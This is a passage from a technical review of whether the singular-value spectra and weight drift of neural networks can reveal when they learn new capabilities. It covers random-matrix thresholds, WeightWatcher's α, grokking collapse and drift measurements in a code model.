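The error drops sharply, stays nearly flat from 1.5τ to 2τ, then falls again. The data and the learning rate were constant, so the second drop wasn't caused by a change in either, though the curve alone might suggest one.

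Small starting weights keep the stages apart. If a₀ is 0.1 instead of 0.001, the half-learning times are 0.46τ and 1.10τ, and the weak component is already 10% learned at the start, so the two rises overlap.

The theory predicts that one singular value per component will rise in each layer. Since the layers contribute equally to a, the singular value in each is the square root of a. It therefore reaches half its final size when a is only a quarter of s, which happens 0.55τ/s before the network has half learned the component. This apparent lead is about 550 steps for the weak component above, and is due entirely to the square root.

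The early part of the curve gives a more useful warning. While a is small, it grows as a₀e^(2st/τ), so its logarithm rises linearly, with a slope that gives s. An observer who could measure that slope at 1τ, when the network has learned less than 1% of the weak component, could calculate when the network would learn the rest.

Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulated networks learning 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree. The formula was a reasonable approximation for a linear network with small random starting weights and for a nonlinear tanh network, though they warn that the tanh result probably depends on the problem. They calculated the strength of each component in the tanh network from its outputs on the training patterns, so the experiment is evidence of staged learning in the network's behaviour, but not in the singular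 values of its weights.

### How strong a signal has to be

The early exponential growth is easy to measure only if the matrix contains nothing else. Real networks start from random weights, whose singular values hide a component while it is still small.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, calculated what happens when a weak pattern is added to a large random matrix. In the square case, the entries are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1/n, where n is the number of rows. The singular values then fill the range from 0 to 2, and their histogram has the shape of a quarter-circle. The added pattern is a rank-one matrix, one that responds to a single input direction and produces a single output direction, with strength θ. As n grows, the largest singular value of the sum approaches

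θ + 1/θ if θ is greater than 1, and 2 otherwise.

This sudden change at θ = 1 is called the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché (BBP) transition, after the mathematicians who described it for a related kind of matrix. The direction of the largest singular value also begins to align with the true pattern at this threshold. Their squared overlap (1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation) is 0 below the threshold and 1 − 1/θ² above it.

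| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

At θ = 0.9, the largest singular value is the same as for pure noise, and its direction gives no information about the pattern. The formula θ + 1/θ, which would give 2.01, does not apply below the threshold. At θ = 1.5, the largest singular value is a clear outlier, and its direction roughly matches the pattern's. Just above the threshold, the outlier is hard to use in practice because the largest singular value of a finite random matrix also varies slightly by chance.

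A subtask can be working before the spectrum contains any sign of it, because the rest of the network could already use the pattern at θ = 0.9. If n is 1,000 and the input lies exactly along the pattern's input direction, the response along its output direction is 0.9, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. The signal is 28 times that standard deviation, so a later layer that reads from this direction would receive it nearly clean, as would a researcher who knew both directions. The pattern doesn't show up in the singular values because the largest one is the strongest response over all possible directions, and with so many directions, noise alone always produces a response of 2 in at least one.

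An outlier can also appear when the signal has not grown. Suppose the loss holds the pattern's strength at 0.9 while weight decay removes a thousandth of the noise per step. The outlier depends on the signal's strength relative to the noise, which passes the threshold after about 105 steps.

The threshold depends on the kind of noise. *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2009) had already established similar transitions for eigenvalues across a wide class of random matrices. But a random orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects its input, has no threshold. All its singular values are 1, and adding a pattern of any strength θ moves the largest to (θ + √(θ² + 4))/2. At θ = 0.9 this is 1.55, clearly above the original 1. Orthogonal starting weights are practical, and Saxe and colleagues recommended them for training deep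 networks, so the choice of initialization can determine whether the same amount of learning is visible.

The threshold also does not help with every matrix that training produces. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) reports that in matrices built from recent updates to two transformers, even the smallest of ten singular values was 8 to 63 times the threshold.

### Outliers that form during training

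The theorem concerns a fixed matrix. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, followed the transition through training. In their main model, a student matrix with random starting weights learns to imitate a teacher, which is a single rank-one pattern of strength 1. With unlimited, uncorrelated data and a step size ε, each step moves the student a fraction ε of the way to the teacher, so that after t steps

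W(t) = (1 − ε)^t W(0) + [1 − (1 − ε)^t] W*,

where W* is the teacher. The random starting weights fade as the pattern grows. For a square student whose initial weights have scale σ (σ = 1 puts the largest singular value at 2), the outlier appears when (1 − ε)^t has fallen to 1/(1 + σ).

With σ = 1, the outlier appears when the student is halfway to the teacher, which takes 69 steps if ε is 0.01. By then the student's squared error has fallen to a quarter of its starting value. With the same ε and σ = 0.1, the outlier appears after about 10 steps, when the student has covered 9% of the distance. With σ = 3, it appears after 138 steps, when the student has covered 75%. As in the deep linear theory, the smaller the initial weights, the better the spectrum works as an early signal.

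In this model, the student learns smoothly even though the spectrum changes abruptly. The student's distance from the teacher shrinks by 1% per step before, during and after the transition. The outlier therefore shows when the pattern becomes visible in the spectrum, and it would be a mistake to read it as the moment the student acquired something.

These exact results hold for gradient descent on the full data. Park and colleagues treat stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each update from a small batch of examples, only approximately and near the end of training. For nonlinear networks, their calculation covers only the first layer and one step. With ReLU, that step shrinks the random weights at half the linear network's rate and adds the teacher's pattern at a quarter of the linear network's rate, so an outlier needs a somewhat larger step to form. In simulations, the boundaries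 they calculated for the first step still separated successful from unsuccessful training after 75 steps.

Park and colleagues also trained networks to estimate people's ages from face photographs, using many combinations of step size and initial scale. Since there was no known teacher, they compared the leading singular directions of first-layer weights between runs with different random starts. When training worked well, the runs converged on a shared set of directions. When the signal stayed too weak, the directions were as unrelated as random ones. But with overly large steps, the runs shared one leading direction that closely matched the main source of variation in the photographs, whether or not that variation was related to age. A monitor that flagged every new reproducible direction as learning the task would have flagged this one too.

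An outlier can also disappear later in training. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, studied a linear student network whose training targets contain noise and whose inputs vary more in some directions than in others. In their main example, half the directions have a tenth of the amplitude of the rest. The network learns 100 times more slowly along these weak directions, and by the end of training it has fitted noise there with weights ten times as large as in the other directions.

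Depending on the strength of the teacher's pattern, the outlier never appeared, appeared and stayed, or appeared temporarily until the growing noise absorbed it. Simulations with matrices of 400 to 500 rows showed all three outcomes, including with a more realistic spread of input amplitudes. When all the input directions had equal amplitude, an outlier that appeared never went away.

The teacher's contribution to the weights never shrinks in this model, even as the outlier vanishes. A vanishing outlier therefore means that the pattern is harder to recover from the weights, not that the network has unlearned it. Coeurdoux and colleagues plausibly connect the vanishing outlier with overfitting, but they leave calculating test error to future work. They also note that their model does not produce the heavy-tailed spectra, often summarized by a power-law exponent, that researchers find in real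 trained layers.

### Thousands of facts and no outlier

The examples so far have one or two strong patterns. A language model must also store many separate facts, which may leave no outlier. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) studies the simplest version of this problem. Each fact pairs an input vector (say, for Paris) with an output vector (for France), both chosen at random. A single d by d matrix must turn each input into a vector that matches its paired output better than any other output.

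They calculated that such a matrix can store about p facts, where p ln p = d²/2. With d = 1,000, this is roughly 46,500 facts. The formula is exact only for very large matrices, and their trained networks stored somewhat more. When the matrix holds as many facts as it can, its predicted spectrum is a quarter-circle, the same as that of a matrix of pure Gaussian noise, which stores no facts.

The likely reason is that 46,500 facts have to share 1,000 directions. Each fact contributes something like a rank-one pattern, but with so many patterns, no direction belongs to one fact. The simplest way to store the facts is to add up these rank-one patterns, but this makes the scores of the right answers vary widely, and it reaches the limit at a quarter of the optimal value of p ln p. The optimal matrix instead raises the score of each right answer just above that of its best competitor.

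Restricting the matrix to fewer directions cuts off the lower part of the spectrum without adding outliers. If only half the singular values can be nonzero, the theory predicts that the nonzero ones lie between 0.81 and 2, on a scale where the largest is 2. The limit on p ln p then falls by only about 8%.

The storage limit for the full matrix has a rigorous proof. The predicted spectrum comes from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is usually reliable but not rigorous, and it closely matched the spectra of trained networks. Training changed the spectrum in those experiments because Giorlandino and colleagues built the matrix as a product of two random matrices, whose initial spectrum is not a quarter-circle. A single Gaussian matrix would have a quarter-circle spectrum before and after training, though its spectrum might differ in between.

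This makes memorized facts very hard to detect from the spectrum, at least when the layer is linear and the facts are unrelated. A rule that applies to many examples should be easier to detect, because the examples' contributions can add up along one direction.

### Shared directions and nonlinear layers

A task's strong components need not correspond to what a person would call its subtasks, even when there are only a few of them. Suppose a linear network has to learn two subtasks, each a rank-one pattern of strength 1. If the two input patterns are unrelated, and so are the two output patterns, the task has two components of strength 1, and the network learns both at the same time. If instead the two input patterns have a cosine similarity of 0.6 (where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated), and so do the two output patterns, the singular values of the combined task are 1.6 and 0.4.

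The stronger component is what the subtasks have in common, and the weaker one is the difference between them. Starting from a₀ = 0.001, the network has half learned the stronger component at 2.3τ and the weaker one at 7.5τ. Between those times it gives almost the same output for both inputs. The network first learns a blend of the two subtasks and later learns to tell them apart. The two singular values rise in distinct stages, which an observer could mistake for the network learning one subtask and then the other.

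The learning curves also become harder to predict. The exact solution assumes that different components use separate directions among the hidden units. With random initial weights, these directions overlap, and Saxe and colleagues show that gradient descent separates them as it learns the components, so learning takes longer than the solution predicts. If there are fewer hidden units than components, a linear network ends up with only the strongest components, and the singular values for the weaker ones never settle at full strength.

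Nonlinear layers cause a deeper problem, as modular addition shows. The deep linear theory starts from correlations between individual inputs and outputs. But in the full addition table modulo 113, every answer occurs exactly once for each value of the first number and once for each value of the second, so neither number alone helps predict the answer. Every component therefore has strength zero, except the one reflecting that all answers are equally common, and the theory predicts that there is nothing else to learn. With only 30% of the table as training data, some correlations appear by chance, but learning those would be memorization.

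Yet the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained did learn to add, because its nonlinear operations combine the two numbers. The theory could still describe later stages, once earlier layers have turned the numbers into useful features. But those features change during training, and so do the components the next layer has to learn, so no fixed set of strengths determines the order and timing of the stages in advance.

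The deep linear theory and the teacher-student models also assume plain gradient descent, but researchers usually train transformers with Adam or a related optimizer. Park and colleagues leave open whether the change of optimizer moves the threshold or changes the kind of transition.

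## Spectral measurements in trained networks

The theory predicts a random bulk of singular values, with an outlier for each strong pattern in the task. Image classifiers match this prediction fairly closely. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) describes a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained to recognize objects in small photographs. In the second hidden layer, most singular values kept almost the same distribution as before training, and a few larger ones appeared above them.

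The gaps between neighbouring singular values are a stricter test, because they follow the same statistical law in many kinds of random matrix. Thamm and colleagues measured these gaps in eight trained networks and could not distinguish them from those of a random matrix in any of the eight. They did find differences in the singular vectors, the input directions that go with the singular values. In a random matrix, the components of these vectors look like draws from a normal distribution. The same was true of most singular vectors in the trained layers, but generally not of those with the largest singular values, which suggests that these vectors contain what the network learned.

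A layer can also learn without producing an outlier. Thamm and colleagues trained one network in the lazy regime, where features barely change. After training, its second hidden layer still had almost the spectrum of a random matrix, yet the network classified 50.4% of test images correctly, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary network and 10% for guessing. Most of the learning was in other layers, since restoring this layer's starting weights lowered accuracy only to 42.3%. Training the layer had still raised accuracy by eight percentage points, but its spectrum did not show this. To find such changes, Thamm and colleagues suggest subtracting the starting weights and analysing the difference.

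### The WeightWatcher procedure

In many trained layers, the largest eigenvalues thin out gradually in a long tail, with no clear gap between bulk and outliers. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney described such tails in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They proposed a theory, heavy-tailed self-regularization, in which good training gives a layer a power-law tail. Martin also wrote WeightWatcher, an open-source program that measures the tail from the weights alone. It analyzes each layer separately, in four steps.

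1. Take the layer's weight matrix W, with N rows and M columns (N being the larger), and form the correlation matrix X = WᵀW/N. The eigenvalues λ of X are the squared singular values of W divided by N.
2. Compare these eigenvalues with the Marchenko-Pastur distribution, which they would follow if the weights were independent random numbers with variance σ². This distribution ends at λ₊ = σ²(1 + √(M/N))², which is 4σ² for a square matrix.
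3. Fit a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues is proportional to λ^(−α), to all eigenvalues above a starting point λ_min. The program tries many starting points and keeps the one where the fitted curve comes closest to the data. A smaller α means a heavier tail.
4. Shuffle the entries of W at random and compute the eigenvalues again. Shuffling destroys any pattern in the arrangement of the weights, so the new eigenvalues should follow the Marchenko-Pastur distribution. Martin calls any that lie far beyond its edge correlation traps.

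In this theory, a layer with an α above 5 or 6 is still close to random, and one with an α from 2 up to that level is well trained. The ideal is 2, and lower values indicate overfitting. *SETOL* (2025), a later theory by Martin and Hinrichs, justifies the boundary at 2 on the grounds that a power-law distribution has infinite variance below it, but the variance is infinite for any α up to 3. At 2, the mean becomes infinite as well. In a real matrix both are finite, and a low α means that a few eigenvalues account for most of the squared norm.

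The result is very sensitive to where the tail starts. The standard estimate from n tail eigenvalues is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min).

If the largest eigenvalues of a layer are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, starting the tail at 1 gives α = 1.72, starting it at 2 gives 1.96, and starting it at 4 gives 2.44. The same layer could therefore count as overfitted, nearly ideal or merely well trained. Real tails have more eigenvalues, and setting the start automatically at least makes the result reproducible. But the automatic start may differ between two successive checkpoints, and α can then jump even though the eigenvalues have hardly changed.

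The estimate is also reliable only over a limited range. Martin and Mahoney tested it on artificial matrices whose entries had heavy tails of known strength. It worked well for very heavy tails (α between 1 and 2). For α between 2 and 3, the matrices' finite size distorted it considerably, and for lighter tails it gave no reliable results. If real layers behave similarly, the estimate is least reliable over most of the range that the theory considers healthy.

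According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), the developers of an 11-billion-weight language model nonetheless used α to adjust training and choose between models. They computed it for checkpoints from a late phase of training, in which the model learned from preferred and rejected answers. They do not report testing whether α improved their choices.

### Late collapse of generalization

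The most detailed use of WeightWatcher during training is in Prakash and Martin's *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) and a longer version, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026). Their main network learned to recognize handwritten digits from 1,000 images, with no weight decay and with starting weights eight times the usual size. This kind of artificial initialization can itself hinder learning. The network memorized its training images, then generalized, and reached its best test accuracy after about a million steps.

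Prakash and Martin continued training to ten million steps. Training accuracy stayed perfect, but test accuracy fell to about 50%, which they call anti-grokking. They also describe this as a return to chance, although chance for ten digits would be 10%. Unlike ungrokking, anti-grokking happened without any reduction in the training data.

| | Memorized (100,000 steps) | Best test accuracy (1 million) | Collapsed (10 million) |
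|---|---|---|---|
| α, first layer | 5.0 ± 0.7 | 3.6 ± 0.5 | 0.9 ± 0.4 |
| α, second layer | 2.9 ± 0.7 | 2.3 ± 0.2 | 1.3 ± 0.3 |
| α, mean | 4.0 ± 0.6 | 2.9 ± 0.2 | 1.1 ± 0.3 |
| Traps, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 ± 5.6 |
| Traps, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 ± 0 |

The spreads are hard to interpret, because Prakash and Martin mention various random seeds, list only one in their settings, and never give the number of runs. Taken at face value, α separates the three stages. But α fell throughout training, while test accuracy rose and then collapsed, so a falling α does not show whether the network is improving. A monitor would have to use a fixed boundary at α = 2, and the network performed best at a mean α of 2.9.

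It is also unclear whether α gives advance warning of a collapse in test accuracy. In 2025, Prakash and Martin wrote that α fell below 2 before the collapse and kept falling during it. In 2026, they wrote that α fell below 2 just after test accuracy dropped, but still described it as an early warning.

The later paper treats correlation traps as the main signal and α as a secondary one, but the traps also have two problems. First, when Prakash and Martin added a little weight decay, test accuracy stayed close to its peak, yet two traps appeared in the first layer and one in the second, so the second layer had exactly one trap both in this network and in the one that collapsed. Second, the two versions report different trap counts at the peak of test accuracy without weight decay. The 2025 table has one trap per layer, while the 2026 table has none. The change may be a correction, since a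 separate statistical check in both versions found no trap in the first layer at that point. If the 2025 figure was right, traps were already present when test accuracy peaked.

In one of Prakash and Martin's runs, a rising weight norm would have been a fairly good sign of the collapse, although they argue that older measures, including the norm, fail to detect it. The run started from weights enlarged by a factor of four instead of eight. Its average norm was 17.5 before generalization and 16.8 during it. In the final phase, when average test accuracy fell from 89% to 62%, the norm averaged 27.6, with a wide spread of 8.4.

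### A different pattern on modular addition

In a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, α instead rose as generalization collapsed. Averaged over the network's eight matrices, it was 4.10 in the memorizing network, 2.02 in the generalizing one and 3.89 in the collapsed one, where test accuracy averaged 68%. The standard deviations, 0.83, 0.44 and 0.68, describe variation between matrices, not between runs.

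These results undermine an alpha of 2 as a universal boundary. Alpha was nearly the same before the network generalized as after it stopped generalizing. When test accuracy was at 97%, four of the eight matrices had an alpha below 2 and would have counted as overfitted by that boundary.

Prakash and Martin attribute this to an unreliable fit. In the embedding matrix, which turns numbers into activations, the whole spectrum looked like a power law, so the tail had no clear beginning, and the traps distorted the fit further. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes α poorly suited to automatic detection, because somebody has to inspect the spectra to know whether to trust it. The traps were more consistent, since no matrix had any before the collapse and each had three to seven afterwards.

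The collapsed transformer retained traces of its general method. The six strongest frequencies in its embedding were the same as before the collapse, but their share of the total energy had fallen from 89% to 12%.

### What can survive shuffling

Shuffling keeps the values of the weights but destroys their arrangement, so a trap must come from the values alone. One possible cause is a single very large weight. In a 200 by 200 layer, the threshold for rank-one patterns implies that one weight about 14 times the standard deviation of the others can push an eigenvalue beyond the random edge. Another cause is a small shift in the average weight. In the same layer, a shift of 7% of the standard deviation is enough, because the shifts in all 40,000 weights add up along one direction.

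Both causes are plausible in the collapsed digit network. Its first layer had one weight of −14.78, about 50 times the largest possible starting weight. Prakash and Martin also describe traps as shifting the average weight. A histogram of the weights would have shown either change, with no need to compute eigenvalues.

What a layer computes depends on which inputs its weights connect to which outputs, and shuffling the weights removes this information. Counting traps can therefore reveal that a few weights have grown out of proportion, but not what the network has learned or forgotten.

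Prakash and Martin also examined the leading singular vector of the unshuffled weight matrix. In the first layer, this vector has one component per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image. It looked like noise in the memorizing network, like a smooth ring at the best test accuracy, and like the digit 8 after the collapse. They conclude that the network had memorized a typical training image. This is the most informative of their measurements, but it requires inputs that a person can look at. For deeper layers, they traced the vectors back to the pixels by multiplying them by the earlier weight matrices, which ignores the ReLU operations in between.

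### Independent tests of α

Martin co-developed both theories and wrote the tool, so tests by other researchers are particularly important. Thamm and colleagues tested eight spectra to see whether the tails of trained layers follow a power law, and could reject the power law in six. One layer of VGG19, a large image classifier, narrowly passed the test, but a power law with an exponential cut-off fitted it better. They conclude that α can roughly describe a spectrum but is not a genuine property of its tail.

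The Hill estimator, a standard way to calculate a tail exponent, returns one whether or not the data have a heavy tail, as *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) points out in a study of gradient noise. The fitted exponent, alpha, could still track learning even if no layer had an exact power-law tail.

Mason-Williams and colleagues raise a more damaging objection. In their experiment, resetting layers moved α out of its recommended range while accuracy stayed high. Before the resets, α averaged between 3.8 and 4.8 across the trained networks in every layer. Training had therefore brought α into the recommended range even in layers whose training the networks did not need. Someone watching α during those runs would have seen clear progress that made almost no difference to accuracy.

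When Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced a layer with new random weights, many networks lost most of their accuracy, but the layer's α stayed around 5. A small share of 10,000 untrained layers of 512 by 512 weights already had an α between 2 and 6. The researchers report similar failures in larger image models and in language models with up to about a billion weights.

Researchers who consider α informative disagree about what low values mean. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) treats values below 2 as a sign that parts of a language model have specialized, whereas Prakash and Martin treat them as a sign of overfitting. The two studies use different estimators, so their values may not be comparable. Prakash and Martin also found an unusually large number of layers with α below 2 in two OpenAI language models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They suggest, but did not test, that this may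 harm performance in unpredictable ways.

### A spectrum that settles early

Spectral monitoring has a different problem in language models, because most of the visible change happens very early in training. In *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (ICML 2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues followed four models with between 124 million and 2 billion weights. They divided each matrix's singular values by their sum, which gives the shares Roy and Vetterli used for effective rank, and measured how much those shares changed from step to step.

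In the smallest model, a version of GPT-2, the change peaked at around 0.01 per step within the first 1,000 steps, while the validation loss fell from about 10 to 4. The change then dropped to about 0.0001, and the loss began a long, slow decline. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in the other three models. The weights kept changing, and their cosine similarity to the final weights was still rising gradually long after the singular values' similarity to their own final values was close to 1.

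The comparison exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because singular values are positive and sorted by size, so any two spectra resemble each other. The quarter-circle spectrum of a random matrix has a cosine similarity of 0.85 to a spectrum in which all values are equal, whereas two unrelated weight matrices have a similarity of about zero. But the roughly hundredfold fall in step-to-step change does not depend on this comparison.

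Zhang and colleagues explain the settling by the growth of the weights. They show that for plain gradient descent, one step can change the shares by at most

(1 + √d) · η‖G‖ / Σσᵢ,

where d is the width of the matrix, η the learning rate, ‖G‖ the size of the gradient and Σσᵢ the sum of the singular values. As the weights grow, an update of the same size changes the shares less. Their full theory covers a one-layer transformer whose norms rise at every step, so it is a simplification of the models they trained.

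The experiments show that a network can keep learning while its spectrum changes less. When Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth, the spectral change dropped at once and the loss started to improve again. With weight decay, the spectrum changed more and the final loss was lower. Muon, a newer optimizer, produced about a tenth of the spectral change that Adam did and reached a lower loss. The amount of change therefore depends heavily on the training settings, and Zhang and colleagues advise against using it to measure performance.

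The researchers tracked only the overall loss, so their results don't show when any particular capability appeared. But the loss kept falling for tens of thousands of steps after the spectrum had settled, so the models were still learning. Whatever they learned in that time left the overall shape of the spectrum almost unchanged.

A new outlier could be part of that small remaining change. In the earlier example of a 1,000 by 1,000 random matrix, one new connection raises the largest singular value from 2 to 2.17 and changes the shares by about 0.0002 in total. Once the small GPT-2 model had settled, its shares changed by that much in about two steps. If the connection took 1,000 steps to form, its contribution to each step would be hundreds of times smaller than the ordinary background. The outlier would be easy to see in a list of the largest singular values, but not in a measure that combines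 all of them.

### Effective rank and the role of singular vectors

The same is true of effective rank, which is about 805 for that random matrix and changes by less than 1% when the new connection is added. Since effective rank depends only on the shares, it should also settle early in language models, apart from slow trends.

In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis and colleagues (2024) tracked singular values and vectors in networks for images, speech and language, and in grokking. They found that training generally favours low effective rank and that weight decay strengthens this tendency. This fits with the results of Zhang and colleagues if most of the fall in effective rank comes early or happens gradually over many steps. In either case, the fall would be a poor way to tell when a late capability appeared, at least in a large matrix that serves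 many subtasks.

A network may gain a late capability without any change in its singular values, because a matrix can keep its spectrum while its singular vectors rotate. Mason-Williams and colleagues gave every layer a spectrum with a chosen α, froze the spectrum, and trained only the singular vectors. They tried values of α from 2 to 6, from 10 to 12 and from 18 to 20, and report that networks can generalize well whether or not α is in the recommended range. Training did not change any network's norm, effective rank or α, so no measure based on the singular values alone could have detected anything the networks learned.

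## Drift: how far the weights move and in which directions

Drift would have reflected what the networks with frozen singular values learned, because rotating the singular vectors changes the entries of a matrix. But weights keep moving even when a network is learning nothing new, so drift alone doesn't show that the network has gained a capability.

### Distance compared with a random walk

Suppose each training step changes a weight by a small amount s. If every change has the same sign, the weight moves sD in D steps. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the weight typically moves s√D. Over 25,000 steps, these distances are 25,000s and about 158s.

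Optimizers like Adam roughly standardize the size of each update, so s is close to the learning rate η, and the random-walk distance is about η√D. Drift near this baseline suggests successive steps are unrelated. Drift well above it means the steps share a direction, and drift below it means later steps partly undo earlier ones. Over 25,000 steps, even a steady push of 0.6% of the step size moves a weight about as far as all the random changes together.

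The square root also complicates comparisons between unevenly spaced checkpoints. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, used checkpoints 5,000 steps apart early in the main part of training and 91,000 steps apart at the end. If the weights followed an unchanging random walk, drift divided by the number of steps would fall by a factor of √(91,000/5,000), or about 4.3, between the first gap and the last. An observer could easily mistake this fall for the network settling down. Wilam describes a related error in the study's first analysis, which compared each checkpoint with a later one. The last checkpoints could be compared only with nearby ones because training ended soon after them. Less changes over a shorter gap, so the neurons behind 12 of the Python constructs wrongly seemed to settle. Comparing checkpoints a fixed distance apart avoids this problem.

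### A code model that keeps moving

Wilam studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for writing code, over about two trillion tokens of training. After a short warm-up, the learning rate stayed at 0.0003, which removes one common cause of changes in drift. Wilam measured the movement of three matrices in the twelfth of the model's 24 layers.

Over gaps of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, these weights moved 0.65 of the random-walk distance early in training and 0.30 of it late. For a gap of 25,000 steps, the random-walk baseline is 0.0003 × √25,000 ≈ 0.047 per weight, so the typical movement fell from about 0.031 to 0.014. Successive steps increasingly cancelled each other, and Wilam describes the weights as moving within a shrinking region. The baseline assumes an optimizer from the Adam family, but the model's release does not name the one used. If the assumption is wrong, both ratios change, but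 the late ratio is still lower than the early one.

The norms of the three matrices grew by 81 to 89% over the same training. This growth alone does not show that the movement was more than random, because in a space with millions of dimensions a random walk is almost always perpendicular to the starting weights and so increases the norm. Moving 1.5 times the starting norm in a perpendicular direction raises the norm by 80%. Because the matrices grew, drift slowed more in relative terms than in absolute terms. Late drift was only about a quarter as large as early drift when measured against the size of the matrices.

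To compare this movement with what the model could do, Wilam followed 169 constructs of the Python language, such as the keyword "for" and the function "len". For 16 of them, the grammar sometimes determines or strongly constrains the next token, so the loss at those positions directly tests whether the model has learned the rule. That loss stopped improving within the first 4% of training, then stayed flat in 20 of 24 measured series and rose in the other four.

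The neurons behind this behaviour kept changing, although the behaviour itself persisted. Wilam defined the carriers of a construct as the 5% of neurons that respond most to it, and none of the 169 carrier sets had settled by the end of training. Removing the current carriers at that point raised the loss by 0.40 nats (the unit of cross-entropy) more than removing random neurons did. Removing the neurons that had been carriers 4% of the way through training instead had an effect Wilam could not distinguish from that of removing random neurons.

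Wilam had predicted that the carriers would settle, but reports that they did not. The results best fit the explanation that many sets of neurons can do the same job and that noise in the training updates moves the network among them. Neurons that left a carrier set came back later in 57% of cases, compared with 17% for similar neurons outside it. However, the model's loss on its whole training corpus was still falling, so some of the movement probably came from learning other things.

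The weights of the carriers moved as far as those of random neurons in the same layer, to within 1.4%. This is the most discouraging result for detection, because distance alone would not have identified the neurons that mattered for a construct. The measurements come from one layer of one model in one training run. Because the first checkpoint already contained nearly all the constructs in some form, the measurements show that drift continues after a capability has formed, but not whether it changes while one is forming.

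### Learning rate, warm-up and optimizer

A training schedule can change drift sharply even when the network gains no new capability. The random-walk distance is proportional to the learning rate, so cutting the rate to a tenth cuts the distance to a tenth.

Warm-up has the reverse effect. Many training runs raise the learning rate gradually from zero to its full value η, as OpenCoder's did over its first 2,000 steps. If the rise is linear and the steps are random, the weights move about 9η in the first 1,000 steps, 24η in the next 1,000, and 32η in every 1,000 after that. Drift per interval more than triples, so a monitor that used the first interval as its baseline would raise an alarm in every such run.

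A similar problem arises at the end of training. Wilam also examined a branch of the code model's training in which the learning rate decayed, and the carriers changed more slowly for all 169 constructs. But the training data changed at the same time, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible for the slowdown.

Drift also depends on the optimizer. With plain gradient descent, the steps shrink along with the gradient, so drift slows once the network fits its data. Adam largely removes this effect by rescaling its updates. *Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the weights of a small image classifier moved in the first 100 steps, relative to the spread of their starting values. With momentum optimizers, which carry over part of the previous update, this distance rose quickly and then leveled off, while with plain gradient descent it rose more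 slowly and almost steadily. For each optimizer, a higher learning rate made the weights move faster and farther.

Early in training, weights can drift in a consistent direction even when there is nothing to learn. Shvetsov and colleagues trained a five-layer network on random inputs paired with random targets, and the average weight became negative in every layer except the first. At the start of training, the later layers are random, so they turn activations into outputs unrelated to the targets. Shrinking the activations reduces the resulting error whatever the targets are. Because ReLU outputs are never negative, lowering the weights that receive them shrinks the next layer's activations. This doesn't apply to the first layer, whose inputs have not passed through a ReLU. Shvetsov and colleagues proved the effect only for ReLU networks without normalization at the start of training, but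 they observed the same tendency with other activation functions and in larger architectures.

A control run for drift needs the same schedule and optimizer as the run it is compared with. Training the same network on data with shuffled answers would be a reasonable choice, although the network could still memorize the shuffled answers.

### The main direction of the path

Two networks can move equally far through weight space along paths of different shapes, which principal component analysis can describe. For each checkpoint, a researcher calculates every weight's displacement from its starting value, then subtracts that weight's average displacement over all checkpoints. The first principal component is the direction in which the results vary most, and its share of the total variance measures how close the path is to a straight line. The share is 100% for a straight path.

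*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proved that a long random walk in many dimensions has most of its variance in the first few principal components. With equal steps, the kth component's share is 6/(π²k²), which gives 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three. When two image classifiers were trained for comparison, their variances resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift added.

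Most of the evidence linking the direction of drift to grokking comes from four preprints by a single author, Yongzhong Xu, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In one of them, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), Xu trained two-layer transformers on six operations modulo 97 and saved their attention matrices every 100 steps. In networks that grokked, the first principal component accounted for 68 to 83% of the variance. Xu calls the path of these weights essentially one-dimensional.

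That description is too strong, because nearly all of each step could still be random. Xu compared the paths with random walks whose steps had the same lengths, and the observed shares were 5 to 20 standard deviations higher, so the steps had some direction in common. But a steady push that carries the weights as far over the whole run as the random steps do would raise the first component's share only from 61% without the push to about 74%, which is inside Xu's range. In a run of 3,000 steps, that push would be 1.8% of the length of each step. The networks trained without weight decay also had moderately high shares.

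Xu then tested whether the share changes before a network generalizes by recalculating it at each checkpoint from all the checkpoints so far. In one run on Dyck, the task of tracking nested brackets, the share peaked at step 600 and eventually fell from 87% to 52%. The network grokked 2,300 steps after the peak, at step 2,900. On SCAN, the command-translation task, the share kept rising after the network generalized. Xu reports that modular arithmetic follows the Dyck pattern, although the original study describes the concentration there as increasing as grokking progresses.

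The lead on Dyck depends on the definition of grokking. Step 2,900 is when test accuracy had stayed at 98% or more for three evaluations. Elsewhere in the same preprint, Xu dates grokking from the first step with 95% accuracy. The run with that random seed reached 95% at step 600, when the share peaked, so there was no lead by that definition.

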